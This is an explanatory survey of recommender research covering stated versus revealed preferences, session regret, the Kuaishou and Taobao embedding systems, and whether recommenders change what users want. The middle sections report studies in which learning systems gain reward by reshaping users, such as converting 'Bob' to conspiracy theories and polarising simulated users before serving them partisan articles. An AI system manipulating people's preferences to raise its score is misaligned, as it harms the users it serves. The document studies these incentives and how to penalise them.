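In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) let 20 young American adults build a feed and looked at how it differed from one that maximises engagement.

The researchers first used a survey to find people whose behaviour and stated preferences conflicted. Respondents had one minute to scroll through eight Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight new posts of the same kinds, according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. The researchers counted a conflict when someone engaged with a kind of low-quality news but gave that kind at most one coin.

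By this definition, 34 of the 38 eligible respondents had a conflict, but the definition was easy to meet. Ten coins across eight posts is an average of 1.25 each, and someone who spread the coins as evenly as possible would give six of the posts just one. A single click on one of those six could count as a conflict. Kim and colleagues did not interview the four people without a conflict, because they wanted to learn how people understood the gap, not how common it was.

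In the interviews, each participant chose one of three fictional users (a liberal activist, an undecided "free thinker" or a young conservative) and arranged an ideal feed for that person from 15 posts. The researchers compared this feed with a ranking of the same posts by total engagement on Facebook.

Their measure, rank-biased overlap, compares the top post in two lists, then the top two, the top three and so on:

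RBO = (1 − p) · (A₁ + p·A₂ + p²·A₃ + …)

Here A₃, for example, is the share of posts that the two lists' top threes have in common, and p, which is between 0 and 1, determines how much the lower positions count. Scores range from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. If p is 0.5, swapping the first two posts in a list reduces its overlap with the original to 0.5, while swapping the third and fourth reduces it only to 0.96. This weighting suits feeds, where the top posts get most of the attention.

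The participants' feeds overlapped with the engagement ranking less than randomly arranged feeds did, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Participants must therefore have tended to put the most engaging posts low down or leave them out. On average, a random shuffle would have matched their feeds better than the engagement ranking did.

This result doesn't mean that people would prefer a random feed to the one on their phone. The engagement ranking was the same for everyone, and the researchers had deliberately included conspiracy pages and hyper-partisan sources among the posts. Participants were also deciding what a fictional person should see, which is not quite the same as choosing for themselves.

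Four of the 20 produced something close to the engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose, one because they reasoned that a company would want to keep people on its site. The other two wanted a trustworthy feed but didn't know which American news sources were reliable. Someone can want accurate news and still be unable to identify it, so a platform that asked such a user to rate individual posts would draw the wrong conclusion about what they want.

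### Regret after a session

Regret is a useful measure because people feel it about something they have just done, not about an ideal feed. It is also close to the reflective self's judgment in the two-selves model.

*Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026) followed 21 people, mostly undergraduates, for a week. A phone app prompted them to rate their regret from 1 to 7 after they used social media, and they rated 1,445 sessions. The average rating was 3.46, slightly below the midpoint of 4, so people did not strongly regret the typical session.

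Session length correlated only weakly with regret (0.20), and alone accounted for about 4% of the variation. Answers to a question about whether people had spent more time than they intended correlated more strongly (0.48), accounting for about 23%. In a model that included both, overshooting the intended time had four times the effect of length. The paper also cites a study by Lukoff and colleagues of 86,402 sessions of app use, in which length did not predict how meaningful a session felt.

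A long session may therefore be fine if the person planned it. But the comparison somewhat exaggerates the value of knowing people's intentions, because participants reported both their regret and their original intention in the same survey, after the session. Someone who regretted scrolling could easily remember having meant to stop sooner, even if they hadn't.

Regret also varied between apps, averaging 3.80 for YouTube, 3.61 for TikTok, 2.53 for X and 1.70 for LinkedIn. The video recommenders may explain some of this difference, but people may also find it easier to excuse time on a site that feels like work.

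*What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2024) collected a screenshot every five seconds from the phones of 17 Android users. A language model sorted 34,313 of these screenshots by activity, and at the end of each day participants rated how much they regretted each session. They most regretted sessions spent mostly on recommended posts or comments. They regretted viewing posts from accounts they followed somewhat less, and messaging and searching the least.

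The difference in regret between recommended and followed posts matters most here, because both appear in the same apps and people scroll through both. On Instagram, people tended to start with messages and followed accounts and move on to recommended posts after about a minute, so some of the regret about recommended posts might come from sessions that went on too long. But a larger share of recommended posts still predicted more regret after Guo and colleagues accounted for session length, the app and the reason for opening it.

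When people opened an app to communicate, their average regret was only slightly higher if they strayed into other activities (3.02) than if they only communicated (2.87). It was much higher, at 3.95, when they had meant to browse social media from the start, so people can regret doing what they intended to do.

The two studies used small samples of volunteers, and having to judge every session may make people more critical of their habits. The studies are therefore better evidence about which kinds of use people regret than about how much the population regrets.

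### Clicks that lead to disappointment

Some unwanted engagement may be detectable without asking users. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes two states between interest and disinterest. In hesitation, a user is unsure about an item and spends time or effort finding out. In tolerance, a user starts curious, realises the item isn't what they wanted, but carries on for a while. Most systems would record either as a successful click.

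The researchers surveyed members of a large Chinese community for software developers, and received 5,556 valid responses to one survey and 2,879 to another. In the first, 94% said they had hesitated over a recommendation. In the second, 59% said they felt frustrated or felt they had wasted their time when they looked at something for a while and found it uninteresting, and 70% said they would stop using a platform where this kept happening. The last figure deserves little weight because the question was hypothetical, and saying you would leave a platform is much easier than leaving it.

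Zou and colleagues then looked for signs of tolerance in users' behaviour. On the shopping site Taobao, they counted clicks that led to neither a purchase nor a save. On the video app Kuaishou, they looked for people watching a smaller share of a video than usual. On both platforms, users who did this more in one week were more likely to be less active the next. Disappointing items may have driven them away, but someone who is already losing interest in an app will also click idly and close videos early.

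An A/B test avoids this problem. The researchers worked with a Chinese video platform whose ranking model had learned to treat every click as a success. The new versions counted a click as a full success only if the user watched a larger percentage of the video than they did on average. Two groups of 80,000 users got a model that treated below-average views as failures. Two more groups got a model that treated these views as weak successes, with less weight the further they fell below average. Each test lasted a week.

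| Group | How the model treated short views | Change in next-day retention | Change in time on the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failures | +0.67% | −1.18% |
| 2 | Failures | +0.36% | −1.28% |
| 3 | Weak successes | +0.15% | +0.03% |
| 4 | Weak successes | +0.58% | −1.77% |

Retention here is the share of users who come back the next day. The daily results ranged from −1.82% to +2.70%, too noisy for any single week to be convincing. But retention rose on 21 of the 28 test days, which would be unlikely if the change had no effect.

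In three of the four groups, people spent less time on the platform but were more likely to return. Both measures record behaviour, yet they rank the models differently, so part of the problem with clicks and viewing time exists whether or not surveys are trustworthy. But Zou and colleagues did not ask the users in the test whether they were more satisfied, and people can return to an app out of habit. Their definition of tolerance is also crude. Nobody can watch every video for longer than their own average, so some of the short views must have been of videos that people liked well enough.

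### The case for trusting behaviour

When clicks and surveys conflict, many people in the industry would trust the clicks. The blog post *Revealed and Stated Preferences* quotes the business analyst Ben Thompson, who argues that what Facebook's users do is a far better indicator than what they say. Economists have traditionally agreed, because stated preferences may fail to predict behaviour and people may give the answer they think a researcher wants.

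Sceptics can also point out that recommenders are useful, since hardly anyone would swap their Netflix or YouTube recommendations for titles drawn at random from the whole catalogue. These studies are consistent with that, because the engagement ranking that did worse than random feeds wasn't personalised. But random selection from a huge catalogue is easy to beat. Compared with a feed of the accounts people had chosen to follow, Twitter's algorithm was only 0.06 standard deviations better.

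The objection that the overall gap is small has better support. That same figure was at least positive, and engagement clearly contains information about what people want. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) found that people on one short-video platform watched and interacted more than usual with videos they called satisfying, and less than usual with those they called unsatisfying. On X, likes and reposts fitted users' values. The larger conflicts were in particular places, such as political tweets, replies, and sessions that ran longer than people intended. An average over everything in a feed can hide these conflicts, but treating political Twitter as typical of all recommendation would be just as misleading.

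The Twitter experiment offers some evidence that people don't simply describe the person they would like to be when asked what they want. A participant trying to make a good impression would presumably have welcomed opposing views and rejected attacks on opponents. Selecting tweets by participants' actual answers removed many tweets by opponents and left attacks on opponents about as common. The answers are easier to believe because they are not very flattering.

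Unlike the Twitter users, the young adults in the curation study made feeds that mixed left-wing and right-wing sources about as much as the engagement ranking did, and many of them spoke of the importance of balance. This difference could be due to a desire for social approval, since they were on a video call with a researcher who had asked them to explain their choices. It could also be because they were choosing for fictional people, from a set of posts that the researchers had balanced in advance. Kim and colleagues used fictional people to reduce the pressure to look good, but this may have encouraged participants to say what others ought to read.

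People's stated preferences can also change when the content does not, a weakness that none of these measurements addresses. In an experiment by Alqabandi, Tierney and colleagues (2026), people judged identical posts from a fictional platform, and half of the participants had the option of filtering out toxic political content. Those with the option were more satisfied with the platform, but those who chose to filter rated the posts as more hostile than similar people without the option did. A company that targeted satisfaction scores could therefore raise them by offering a control, without improving its recommendations.

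The hardest objection is that people might ask for documentaries, get them and then cancel their subscriptions, in which case their request may not have been the better guide. The Twitter and curation studies can't resolve this, because no participant used the feed they had asked for over a long period. The tolerance experiment followed real users and found that a platform could discount some of their clicks without driving them away. But it lasted only a week per group, and it only changed how the platform interpreted behaviour and gave users no say in what they saw.

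## Can a recommender change what its users want?

The surveys and models described so far assess how well a recommender serves the preferences a user has at one moment. But tastes change, partly because of what people see. Someone who has never cared about chess may be following tournaments after a month of chess videos, and may be glad of it. This makes alignment difficult because a recommender that can change what people want can raise its score without serving them any better.

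*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes the problem for a system scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. The system can raise its score by learning to predict better, or by changing its audience so that clicks become easier to predict. The audience can change in this way because people's interests shift or because people with hard-to-predict interests leave.

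### Planning ahead

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximise its total reward over a sequence of decisions. For a recommender, the reward is usually engagement, and the sequence can cover many sessions. *PrefRec* (Xue, Cai et al., 2022) trains such a system on a labeller's comparisons between users' histories, in which the labeller favours users who became more active. Users may become more active because the service improved or because they themselves changed, and these labels don't show which. Any reward that arrives after the session, such as retention, has the same problem.

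*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the incentive to change users' preferences with the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would come to like them if he did. Showing him the first one loses the system 100 points but turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so every later one earns 100 points. The running total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three. A system that looks one step ahead therefore doesn't show Bob conspiracy theories, while one that plans for three steps or more does.

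They also prove a more general result for cases where a user has two possible sets of preferences and the change from one to the other is irreversible. If the average reward per step is higher after the change than it could be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always bring the change about. The system loses reward only while making the change, and over a long enough period the higher average reward outweighs that loss.

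A system that predicts only the next click has no reason to make that investment. But shortening the horizon can make other problems worse. Clickbait gets a click now but makes people distrust later recommendations. A next-click system doesn't account for that distrust, so it keeps choosing clickbait, whereas a system that plans ahead would avoid it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

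Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested whether a standard learning algorithm would learn such a strategy by itself. The algorithm made 30 consecutive recommendations to a simulated user, each time choosing an article from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user started with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking either of the others. The researchers built in one effect, loosely based on studies of polarisation. Seeing the other side's articles made users more likely to click on their own side's, up to a 75% chance.

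With left-wing users, the algorithm learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the sequence inferring their political leaning. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing articles, although they rarely clicked on them. Then it switched to left-wing articles and collected the extra clicks. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed centrists, whose tastes it couldn't usefully change, what they already liked.

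The algorithm could only find this effect because the researchers had built it in. The polarising strategy also earned rewards similar to those of a crude rule that recommended at random for ten steps, then stuck with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans consider this a further reason to worry, because repeated training kept arriving at the polarising strategy even though a milder one was almost as good. It is also mildly encouraging, because a company in a setting like this could give up the polarising strategy without losing much reward.

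### Incentives that designers don't intend

Training a recommender only on the next click may not stop it from changing what users want. Krueger and colleagues explain why by separating three conditions. An incentive is present if some behaviour would raise the score, revealed if a learner would pick up that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the learner actually does so. Next-click training leaves the incentive to change users in place and relies on it not being revealed.

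One test of this uses a game in which a system plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round than cooperating, but it lowers the next round's reward by a full point. A system trained only on the current round's reward should therefore defect. If it cooperates, it is giving up reward now for reward later, which is the pattern behind Bob's conversion.

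Simple learners defected, as intended. Many stopped when the researchers added population-based training, a tuning method that runs many copies of a system in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. No individual copy planned ahead, but those that happened to cooperate scored well and were duplicated. Q-learning, another common algorithm, failed even without this tuning. It cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, although it was set to ignore future rewards.

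In a simulated news recommender, population-based training made accuracy rise faster. It also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster, and the audience usually ended up with only one type of user. Some drift in interests was certain because the simulation assumed that seeing an article increases interest in its topic. The experiment therefore shows only that changing the training method can speed up drift while the goal stays the same.

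Krueger and colleagues tried to fix this by rotating the learners among separate copies of the environment, so that no learner stayed in one copy long enough to benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the simple game but not in the news simulation.

Real platforms may have a similar weak point. Instagram runs long tests of its ranking weights on live users and chooses between versions partly by their effects on users' later behaviour, even if each ranking model only predicts responses to the next item. There is no public evidence that such tests have favoured versions that change users' tastes, but training the models to predict the next click doesn't rule it out.

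### Drift without an incentive

A recommender can also move its users when nothing in its training rewards it for doing so. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, analyse a system that assumes fixed preferences and simply tries to learn them, while the user's preferences drift towards whatever it recommends. In simplified notation,

chance of recommending an item ∝ exp(a · predicted liking)

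new preference = old preference + β · (recommended item − old preference)

Here a determines how strongly the system favours items it predicts the user will like, and β is the user's sensitivity, which decreases over time. When a = 0, the system recommends items at random.

The simplest case has two items, at −1 and +1 on a scale of taste. A user's preference y can settle only where y = tanh(a · y), where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. If a is 1 or less, the only solution is 0, so even a user who starts at 0.9 drifts to the middle. If a is 2, a user who starts slightly to one side tends to end up at about 0.96 on that side, and the system then recommends that side's item 98% of the time. Lankireddy and colleagues prove that the same thing happens with more items. Below a certain value of a, all users end up at the same point. When a is very large, there can be several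 end points, and where a user starts partly determines which one they reach.

In each of these cases, the system's estimate ends up equal to the user's actual preference. An engineer who checked its predictions would find them very accurate and might conclude that the system had discovered what the user wanted all along.

Assumptions about how people respond to what they see matter a great deal here. In this model, seeing an item always draws users towards it, whereas Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that articles from the other side push people away. Each effect may occur for some people and content, but neither study estimated them from users' records.

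### Predicting a shift before it happens

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a four-step method for learning from data how users' preferences change, so that a company can check a recommender before releasing it.

1. **Learn how preferences change.** A neural network studies records of what users saw and chose, and estimates what each user's preferences will be at the next step. To get from choices to preferences, the researchers assume that people usually pick the item that fits their preferences best, with some randomness.
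2. **Simulate the new recommender.** The network predicts a choice from the new recommender's first list, adds this choice to the user's history, updates the estimated preferences and repeats the process.
3. **Compare the result with a "safe" baseline.** One baseline is the user's initial preferences. Another is the preferences they would develop if a recommender showed them random items, which the researchers call natural shifts. The comparison asks how much the user would have valued the same items with the baseline preferences.
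4. **Penalise departures.** The recommender is then trained on a combined objective:

value by current preferences + ν₁ · value by initial preferences + ν₂ · value by natural preferences

The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the baselines count. A system that converts Bob would do well on the first term and badly on the other two. The baselines therefore act as a trust region, the range in which the designers are willing to let preferences move.

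The test used simulated users because nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly and check the estimates against them. The simulated users followed an economic theory in which people drift towards tastes that are convenient to satisfy. The researchers also made users with certain tastes more predictable, so a long-term system could gain by moving users towards those tastes. The table gives the total value of the items that users chose, averaged over 1,000 simulated histories, for recommenders trained directly on these users.

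| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-click | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Next-click with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Long-term training raised engagement by 31% over the next-click system, but the items it led users to choose had no value by the users' original standards. The next-click system moved users in the same direction, but less.

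The penalty largely prevented the shift, but it also cut the long-term system's engagement by about 30%, to below that of the ordinary next-click system. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but few companies would agree. Companies seem more likely to accept the penalised next-click system, since it beat the ordinary one in every column of the results, though the researchers describe its behaviour as somewhat arbitrary.

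They judged the systems by the sum of the three columns, on which the penalised long-term system scored 16.05 and the unpenalised one 6.33. The penalised system had trained on that same sum, so its higher score was expected. In a harder test, both systems trained on the learned model of users instead of the users themselves. The method still worked, and the penalised system's true total was 15.52. But the learned model predicted a total of 7.17 for the unpenalised system, more than twice the true total of 3.36. A company using the method would have ranked the two systems correctly but underestimated how much damage the worse one could do.

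### Which self should count?

The method also depends on the baseline, and no baseline is neutral. If the baseline is a user's initial preferences, discovering chess and coming to love it counts as a departure. Random recommendations also influence users, and in the model of Lankireddy and colleagues they pull everyone towards the same average taste. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that any list of safe shifts will be incomplete. They suggest treating departures as a warning that a recommender needs more investigation, which is easier to defend than treating every departure as harm.

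Two years later, Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding whose judgement counts when preferences change. They found a flaw in every rule, although each has a plausible rationale.

| Standard for judging the system | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The user's preferences at each moment | Rewards converting Bob |
| The user's final preferences | Rewards any influence that leaves users approving of the result |
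| The user's initial preferences | Can lock people into views they would have outgrown |
| The preferences they would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that course |
| Preferences at each moment, with no change to their natural course | May permit little more than doing nothing |
| Immediate preferences only | Can favour clickbait |
| One privileged set of preferences, such as those on full reflection | Somebody has to choose the set |
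| Every version of the user must do at least as well as without the system | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

A system that acts on users' initial preferences can still change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek badly wants to become a poet. An assistant acting on this ambition encourages him to write, and he then finds that he hates being a poet. By his original standards, the assistant should keep encouraging him, however miserable he becomes.

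More data would not settle these cases, because the conflict remains even when the researchers assume full knowledge of what each version of a person would prefer. The scores don't settle them either. Bob's scores could equally describe someone who dislikes jazz at first and comes to love it, and most people would be happy for a music service to encourage that. Whether the influence is acceptable depends on facts outside the formula, such as whether it relied on deception.

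One way to avoid part of the problem is to remove the system's incentive to change people's preferences, without telling it which preferences to protect. Krueger and colleagues distinguish this from giving the system an incentive to preserve preferences. They often prefer removing the incentive, since people should be free to change their minds after hearing a good argument. The designer then doesn't have to choose between the old Bob and the new one. But the drift that Lankireddy and colleagues describe would continue, and the designer would still have to decide how much of it to accept.

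Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of which version of a person matters. But a friend usually knows when they are trying to change someone's mind and can be asked about it, whereas a recommender may change a user's mind as a side effect that nobody has looked for.

### A field experiment on X

The best field evidence comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid active American users of X to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological. The main analysis covers the 4,965 people who completed the final survey. Before the experiment, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of switching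 the algorithm on and switching it off.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |

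The effects are in standard deviations, and none in the right-hand column was statistically significant. The shifts from switching the algorithm on were small. For example, 25% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed thought the Trump investigations were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological one. The shifts seem to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure.

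The experiment also recorded which accounts people followed. Among users who started on the chronological feed and shared their account names, 11.7% of those moved to the algorithmic feed followed at least one conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. The chronological feeds of those who were moved then contained about 60% more posts by conservative accounts. Following an account, unlike holding a political opinion, is a choice about future content, so this is the experiment's closest evidence that a recommender changed what people wanted to see.

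People kept following the accounts they had found through the algorithm, and these accounts kept appearing in their chronological feeds, which may also explain why switching the algorithm off did so little. However, people who had chosen the chronological feed may react differently from those who kept the default. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but they can't exclude differences in personality. If their explanation is right, a chronological feed is a poor measure of what users would have wanted without the algorithm.

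Random assignment makes this strong evidence of influence, at least for X in 2023, but it doesn't explain why the algorithm chose those posts. Posts by political activists were more common in the algorithmic feed, where posts averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. A system that promoted popular posts without accounting for their effect on opinions could have produced the same shift. The owner's preferences could also have shaped the ranking. Engagement rose along with the change in opinions, but the experiment didn't test whether one caused the other.

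Whether a recommender has an incentive to change what its users want depends on how "incentive" is defined. Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates one if every best way of pursuing it makes preferences develop differently than they would under a system that does nothing. This includes accidental effects, such as the distrust that clickbait causes. Kasirzadeh and Evans use a narrower test for whether a system exploits its influence. They ask whether the same training would have produced different recommendations in a world where recommendations couldn't change anyone. Nobody can run this test on X's real users, but a company could train one recommender on simulated users whose tastes respond to what they see and another on simulated users whose tastes stay fixed. If the simulated users were realistic, any difference in recommendations would show how the first recommender had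 learned to exploit its influence.

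## Why do perception models trained on general data serve recommendation poorly?

To serve any kind of preference, a recommender also needs information about what its items are. The traditional method gives each item an arbitrary number and learns an embedding for that number from the behaviour of people who saw the item. This works for popular items but not for new ones, and the video app Kuaishou receives tens of millions of new videos, live streams and products every day. *SaviorRec* (Yao, Du et al., 2025) found that on Taobao, number-based embeddings could even make predictions worse for products with fewer than 5,000 page views.

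A perception model can fill this gap because it turns an item's images, sound and text into an embedding, which can describe a video that nobody has watched yet. Companies usually start with a model that was trained on general data for a task other than recommendation.

### What general training teaches

CLIP, a widely used perception model, learned to match images to captions by moving each image's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. Other models learn by predicting hidden words or image patches, and language models by predicting the next word. All these tasks reward a model for recording what things look like or how people describe them.

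*QARM V2* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of toothpaste and ointment. Both come in small printed tubes, so a general model may well place them close together, although people use them for entirely different things. The model could just as easily place toothpaste and dental floss far apart because they look nothing alike, although someone who buys one may want the other. The Kuaishou engineers say they aim to help people discover new things, not to show them look-alikes of what they have already seen.

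General text-embedding models have a similar problem. According to *EncodeRec* (2026), most learn from broad web text, and their training does not specifically target the fine item details that matter in recommendation.

Yao and colleagues measured how much the training data matters. For each product a user had clicked, they retrieved the 30 products with the closest embeddings and checked whether the user later clicked any of them.

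| Training of the perception model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| General images and captions only | 28.56% |
| Plus Taobao's product images and text | 32.36% |
| Plus pairs of products that the same users clicked | 39.28% |
| Plus both | 41.30% |

The general model was useful, but learning from behaviour helped almost three times as much as learning from product descriptions. After training on both, the model grouped Harry Potter books, robes, scarves and wands together, which the general model had not done. However, the test scores models on clicks, so it favours models trained on clicks.

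### Two failures

*QARM* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2024), which describes an earlier system at Kuaishou, gives two reasons why general embeddings work poorly for recommendation. The first is "representation unmatching". The perception model learned to match images with text, while the recommender has to predict what people will do, so closeness in the embedding doesn't measure the kind of similarity that recommendation requires.

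The second problem is "representation unlearning". A company typically computes each item's embedding once, stores it, and feeds it to the ranking model as a fixed input. If clicks show that people who buy toothpaste ignore ointment, the ranking model can change how it uses the two embeddings, but it can't move them apart.

Companies freeze the embeddings mainly to save memory and training time. In *Native Multimodal Representation Learning for Click-Through Rate Prediction in E-Commerce Scenarios*, Yi, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a perception model and a ranking model together on Taobao data. With 50 past items per user, this took 25 times as much memory as training the ranking model alone, and each step took seven times as long.

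QARM addresses the two failures separately. It first retrains the perception model on user behaviour, a step called representation alignment. It then converts the new embeddings into short codes that the ranking model can learn from.

### Retraining by contrast

The retraining data consists of pairs of items that should have similar embeddings, which Kuaishou takes from two recommenders it already runs. One uses Swing, a statistical method that links items clicked by many of the same users. The other pairs the item a user has just clicked with the item from that user's last 50 clicks whose embedding is most similar.

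The pairs have to come from the service that will use them. Luo and colleagues note that links between categories of goods are useful in shopping, while an ordinary video feed benefits more from links within a category.

The perception model then learns by contrast. Yao and colleagues, who use a similar method at Taobao, write the loss for an item i and its partner j as

loss = −log [ exp(s(i, j)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k)/τ) ]

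Here s is the similarity of two embeddings, from −1 to 1, and the sum covers the partner and the other items in the training batch. The temperature τ determines how heavily the loss penalises similar items that are not the partner. The fraction is the true partner's share of the total, so training lowers the loss by pulling partners together and pushing the other items away.

Suppose the item is toothpaste, its partner is dental floss, and the batch also contains ointment and a lamp. With τ = 0.1, the loss changes as follows:

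| | Similarity to floss | Similarity to ointment | Similarity to lamp | Floss's share | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 12% | 2.13 |
| After retraining | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 99% | 0.01 |

Almost all of the initial loss comes from the ointment, since the lamp was already far away. Contrastive training suits the problem of look-alikes because it concentrates on whichever wrong items seem most similar.

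An older approach trains an item's content embedding to move closer to its ID embedding. Luo and colleagues rejected this because it gives each item a single target, which a model can fit without learning anything general. When the model trains on pairs of items instead, toothpaste can be paired with floss, a toothbrush and mouthwash, and the model has to find what they have in common.

### Cutting embeddings into semantic IDs

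A semantic ID is a short code that QARM derives from an item's embedding by repeated clustering. The method, residual K-means, groups the embeddings and represents each group by its average, called a centre. It then subtracts the nearest centre from each embedding and clusters the remainders.

In this small example, each embedding has only two numbers and each level has two groups:

| Item | Embedding | First centre | Left over | Semantic ID |
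|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toothpaste | (9, 3) | A = (8, 2) | (1, 1) | A1 |
| Dental floss | (7, 1) | A = (8, 2) | (−1, −1) | A2 |
| Fishing rod | (3, 9) | B = (2, 8) | (1, 1) | B1 |
| Parasol | (1, 7) | B = (2, 8) | (−1, −1) | B2 |

At the second level, the centre of group 1 is (1, 1) and that of group 2 is (−1, −1). The first part of the code gives the broad kind of item, and the second part gives the item's position within that kind. Adding the two centres for A1 gives (9, 3), the original embedding. With a real catalogue, the sum only approximates the original embedding, and further levels make it closer.

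The ranking model keeps an adjustable embedding for each part of the code and updates it with every batch of clicks, as it would for an ordinary item number. This fixes the second failure without changing the perception model. It also helps new items. For example, a new charcoal toothpaste with the embedding (9.2, 2.6) has A as its nearest first centre, and the remainder, (1.2, 0.6), is closest to group 1, so it gets the ID A1 and starts with everything the ranking model has learned about A1.

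Sharing a code is a drawback when the items differ in ways that matter. If the perception model had placed ointment next to toothpaste, ointment would also be A1, and the ranking model could not use that code to distinguish them. Retraining the perception model therefore has to come before clustering.

Unwanted code sharing was common. In Kuaishou's test, 78% of items shared a code with another item, and looking up a code returned 129 items on average, even though three levels of 4,096 groups allow about 69 billion codes. K-means puts most of its centres where items are densest, so many codes go unused. QARM V2's improved embeddings reduced the proportion of items sharing a code to 52%. Replacing the last level of clusters with an evenly spaced grid reduced it further, to 32%, with 2.5 items per lookup. QARM V2 also gives the ranking model each item's ordinary ID number, so the model can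 still learn what is particular to one product.

Luo and colleagues tested the two fixes separately. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen clicked item above a randomly chosen unclicked one. Engineers at Kuaishou consider an AUC gain of 0.1 percentage points enough to matter commercially.

| Added to the existing ranking model | Change in AUC, advertising clicks | Change in AUC, shopping clicks |
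|---|---|---|
| Retrained embeddings, still frozen | +0.02 | −0.03 |
| Codes from residual K-means | +0.10 | +0.12 |
| These codes plus the numbers of the most similar items | +0.18 | +0.23 |

Retraining alone barely helped, while adjustable codes clearly did. But the existing model already had frozen embeddings from a general model, so the first row shows only that adding a second frozen embedding helped little. Yao and colleagues started from a Taobao model with no perception embeddings and tested on new and rarely viewed products. Their full system raised AUC by 0.83 points, and a version with frozen embeddings raised it by 0.72. Freezing therefore seems less harmful when the recommender otherwise knows very little about an item.

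Codes also make it easier to change one part of a system at a time. *From Raw IDs to Semantic Planning* (2026) identifies their main advantage as separating the alignment of embeddings from the models that use them. *SIDRec* (2026) instead learns the codes together with the ranking model. It combines fixed content embeddings with behavioural embeddings that keep changing, and a learned gate determines how much weight the behavioural embeddings get. Some recommenders generate codes as a language model generates words, though a generated code may not match any item.

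### Pairs that popularity creates

The retraining depends on the quality of its pairs. Xia and colleagues found that Swing readily produced pairs such as soy sauce and laundry detergent, two popular products with no real connection. Suppose that out of a million users, 300,000 click on soy sauce and 200,000 on detergent for unrelated reasons. By chance alone, about 60,000 will click on both. If 1,000 users click on a specialist fishing rod and half of them also click on a matching parasol, that pair has only 500 shared clicks, although the connection is far stronger. The platform makes this worse by showing popular items more often.

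The second source of pairs can match a new item with an unrelated one, because a search through someone's last few clicks always returns the closest item, however dissimilar.

QARM V2 therefore uses a reasoning language model to judge whether the two items in each pair are strongly connected. The prompt includes the items' titles and attributes. It lists similar uses and being often bought together as strong connections, and gives a fishing rod and a parasol as an example of a good pair. This filter rejected more than 10% of the Swing pairs and more than 70% of the pairs from users' recent clicks.

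These percentages don't show exactly how much worse the second source is, because Kuaishou used a small model for the Swing pairs to limit the cost, and one about thirteen times larger for the others. The small model may have accepted pairs that the larger one would have rejected. This kind of filter can also reject real patterns that it can't explain. If people going to a festival buy earplugs and glitter, their clicks connect the two products, but a model judging only the product titles may miss the connection.

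The 2026 version also changed the perception model, which now has to answer questions about each item while it learns from the pairs which items go together. The model compresses the item's text and images into a few special markers, and the engineers gradually remove its access to the original until it has to answer from the markers alone. This helps it keep details about the item that it might otherwise discard.

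With all these changes, retrieval improved. When the system used a user's last ten clicked items to find 200 candidates, those candidates included 12.5% of the user's actual clicks, up from 7.8%, and 20.0% of orders, up from 11.3%. The comparison does not separate the effect of the filter from that of the new perception model.

### What the business gains measure

The companies also ran A/B tests on real users. "New items" in this table includes some that few people had seen.

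| System | Setting | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| QARM | Advertising, new items | Revenue +9.6% to +9.7% |
| QARM | Advertising, other items | Revenue +2.0% to +3.1% |
| QARM | Shopping | Value of sales +1.6% to +2.3% |
| QARM V2 | Advertising | Revenue +4.9% |
| QARM V2 | Shopping | Value of sales +1.0% to +5.6% |
| SaviorRec | Taobao, new items | Clicks +13.3%, orders +13.4% |

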